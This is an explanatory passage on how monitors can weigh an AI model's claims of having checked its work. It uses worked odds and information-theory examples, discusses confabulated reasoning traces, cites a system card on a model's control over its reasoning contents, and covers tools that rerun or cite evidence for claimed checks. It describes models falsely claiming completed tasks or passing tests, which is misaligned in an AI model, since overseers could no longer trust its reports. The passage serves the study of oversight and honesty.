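odds after reading = odds before × (share of right answers with the statement ÷ share of wrong answers with it)

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, and writes "I verified this" with 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Seeing that claim raises the odds that an answer is right to about 4.2 to 1, a probability of 81%. Now suppose the trace instead shows a check that the reader can follow, and that 95% of right answers pass it but only 30% of wrong ones do. A pass raises the probability from 80% to 93%.

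A monitor seldom has the first pair of figures for the model it is watching, and they can change with every round of training. The safest rule is that a stated check should raise confidence only if its content can be inspected, so a claim that appears only in a summary of the trace should not count. An exception is when researchers have measured the pattern for a particular model, since even an unexplained phrase can then carry some information. The rule applies only to raising confidence, and when a model writes that something is wrong, the remark is worth following up even if it gives no reason.

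Li and colleagues warn that a trace can improve a model's answers and still be a poor record of how the model reached them. They use "confabulated" only to describe timing, and they allow that the steps they label this way may contribute in ways their measure does not detect. A monitor should therefore not treat such text as proof of deception.

The problem may grow as models gain more control over what they write in their traces. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also found the model less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it had completed a task, so greater control has not so far come with more false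 reports of that kind.

### Making claims of checking testable

The most direct remedy is to require the trace to include the computation, then rerun it. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts a trace into formal steps. For a calculation, software evaluates the stated expressions with the values from the previous step and compares the result with what the trace claims. "I verified this numerically" contains no expression to evaluate, so the missing computation becomes visible. For a deduction, another language model judges whether the claim follows from the stated premises under a stated rule.

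A trace passes only if every step does, which is harder for long traces. If the judge wrongly rejected 2% of sound steps, independently, only 36% of flawless 50-step traces would pass. Rerunning calculations can help, as Elimelech and colleagues' equation checker raised the accuracy of all three models they tested. But a rerun can only confirm that the arithmetic in a check is right, not that the check could have found the error. Most of the wrong traces that Hegde studied contained no false equation.

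Researchers can also use a second model to test whether a trace contains the steps needed to reach its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) gives the second model the trace and tells it to follow the trace exactly, add no knowledge of its own, and report "no answer found" if it cannot reach an answer. This should expose a missing step in the main argument, but it would not expose an invented check, because the model can reach the answer without it. Researchers could instead ask the second model to work out the result of the check from only the steps shown.

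For claims about files, tests or tools, the trace can cite its evidence. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), each step names the passages that support it. A separate verifier labels the step as supported, contradicted, absent from the context or impossible to verify, and only verified steps count towards the answer. The method also measures whether the evidence justifies the model's stated confidence, o. The verifier estimates the probability that the step is supported, first with the cited passages hidden (p₀) and then with everything visible (p₁). Two quantities follow:

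required = KL(o, p₀)

observed = KL(p₁, p₀)

where KL(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures in bits how far probability a is from probability b. If the observed amount is smaller than the required amount, the evidence does not justify the confidence.

Suppose a model writes "all tests passed" with 95% confidence and cites a log, and the verifier's estimate with the log hidden is 50%. The log must then provide at least 0.71 bits to support the claim. If the log shows only that the tests started, the estimate might rise to 60%, which gives 0.03 bits, so the claim fails. If the log shows that the tests passed, the estimate might rise to 98%, which gives 0.86 bits and is enough. But a log showing that the tests failed could lower the estimate to 2%, which also gives 0.86 bits, so the separate label for contradicted steps is needed because the formula measures the size of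 a change and not its direction.

Both kinds of comparison are made after the model has claimed a check. Training can instead reward accurate reports. Shao and colleagues rewarded their proof verifier for reporting flaws that really existed, and its reports improved. But those reports were about a proof, which the model judging them could also read. A reward for honest reports of checking would need similar access to what the model did, or it would favour reports that sound convincing. Logs provide that access for tool use, but nothing yet provides it for arithmetic the model doesn't write down.

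Anthropic's November 2025 post tested more general methods on models that state things they believe to be false. The methods that worked best were fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception and prompting the model to be honest. These methods should help when a model internally represents that it skipped a check but claims otherwise. They may do less for a model that assumes a program is running because it started the program, since that model believes its own report. It needs to look at the log before it reports.
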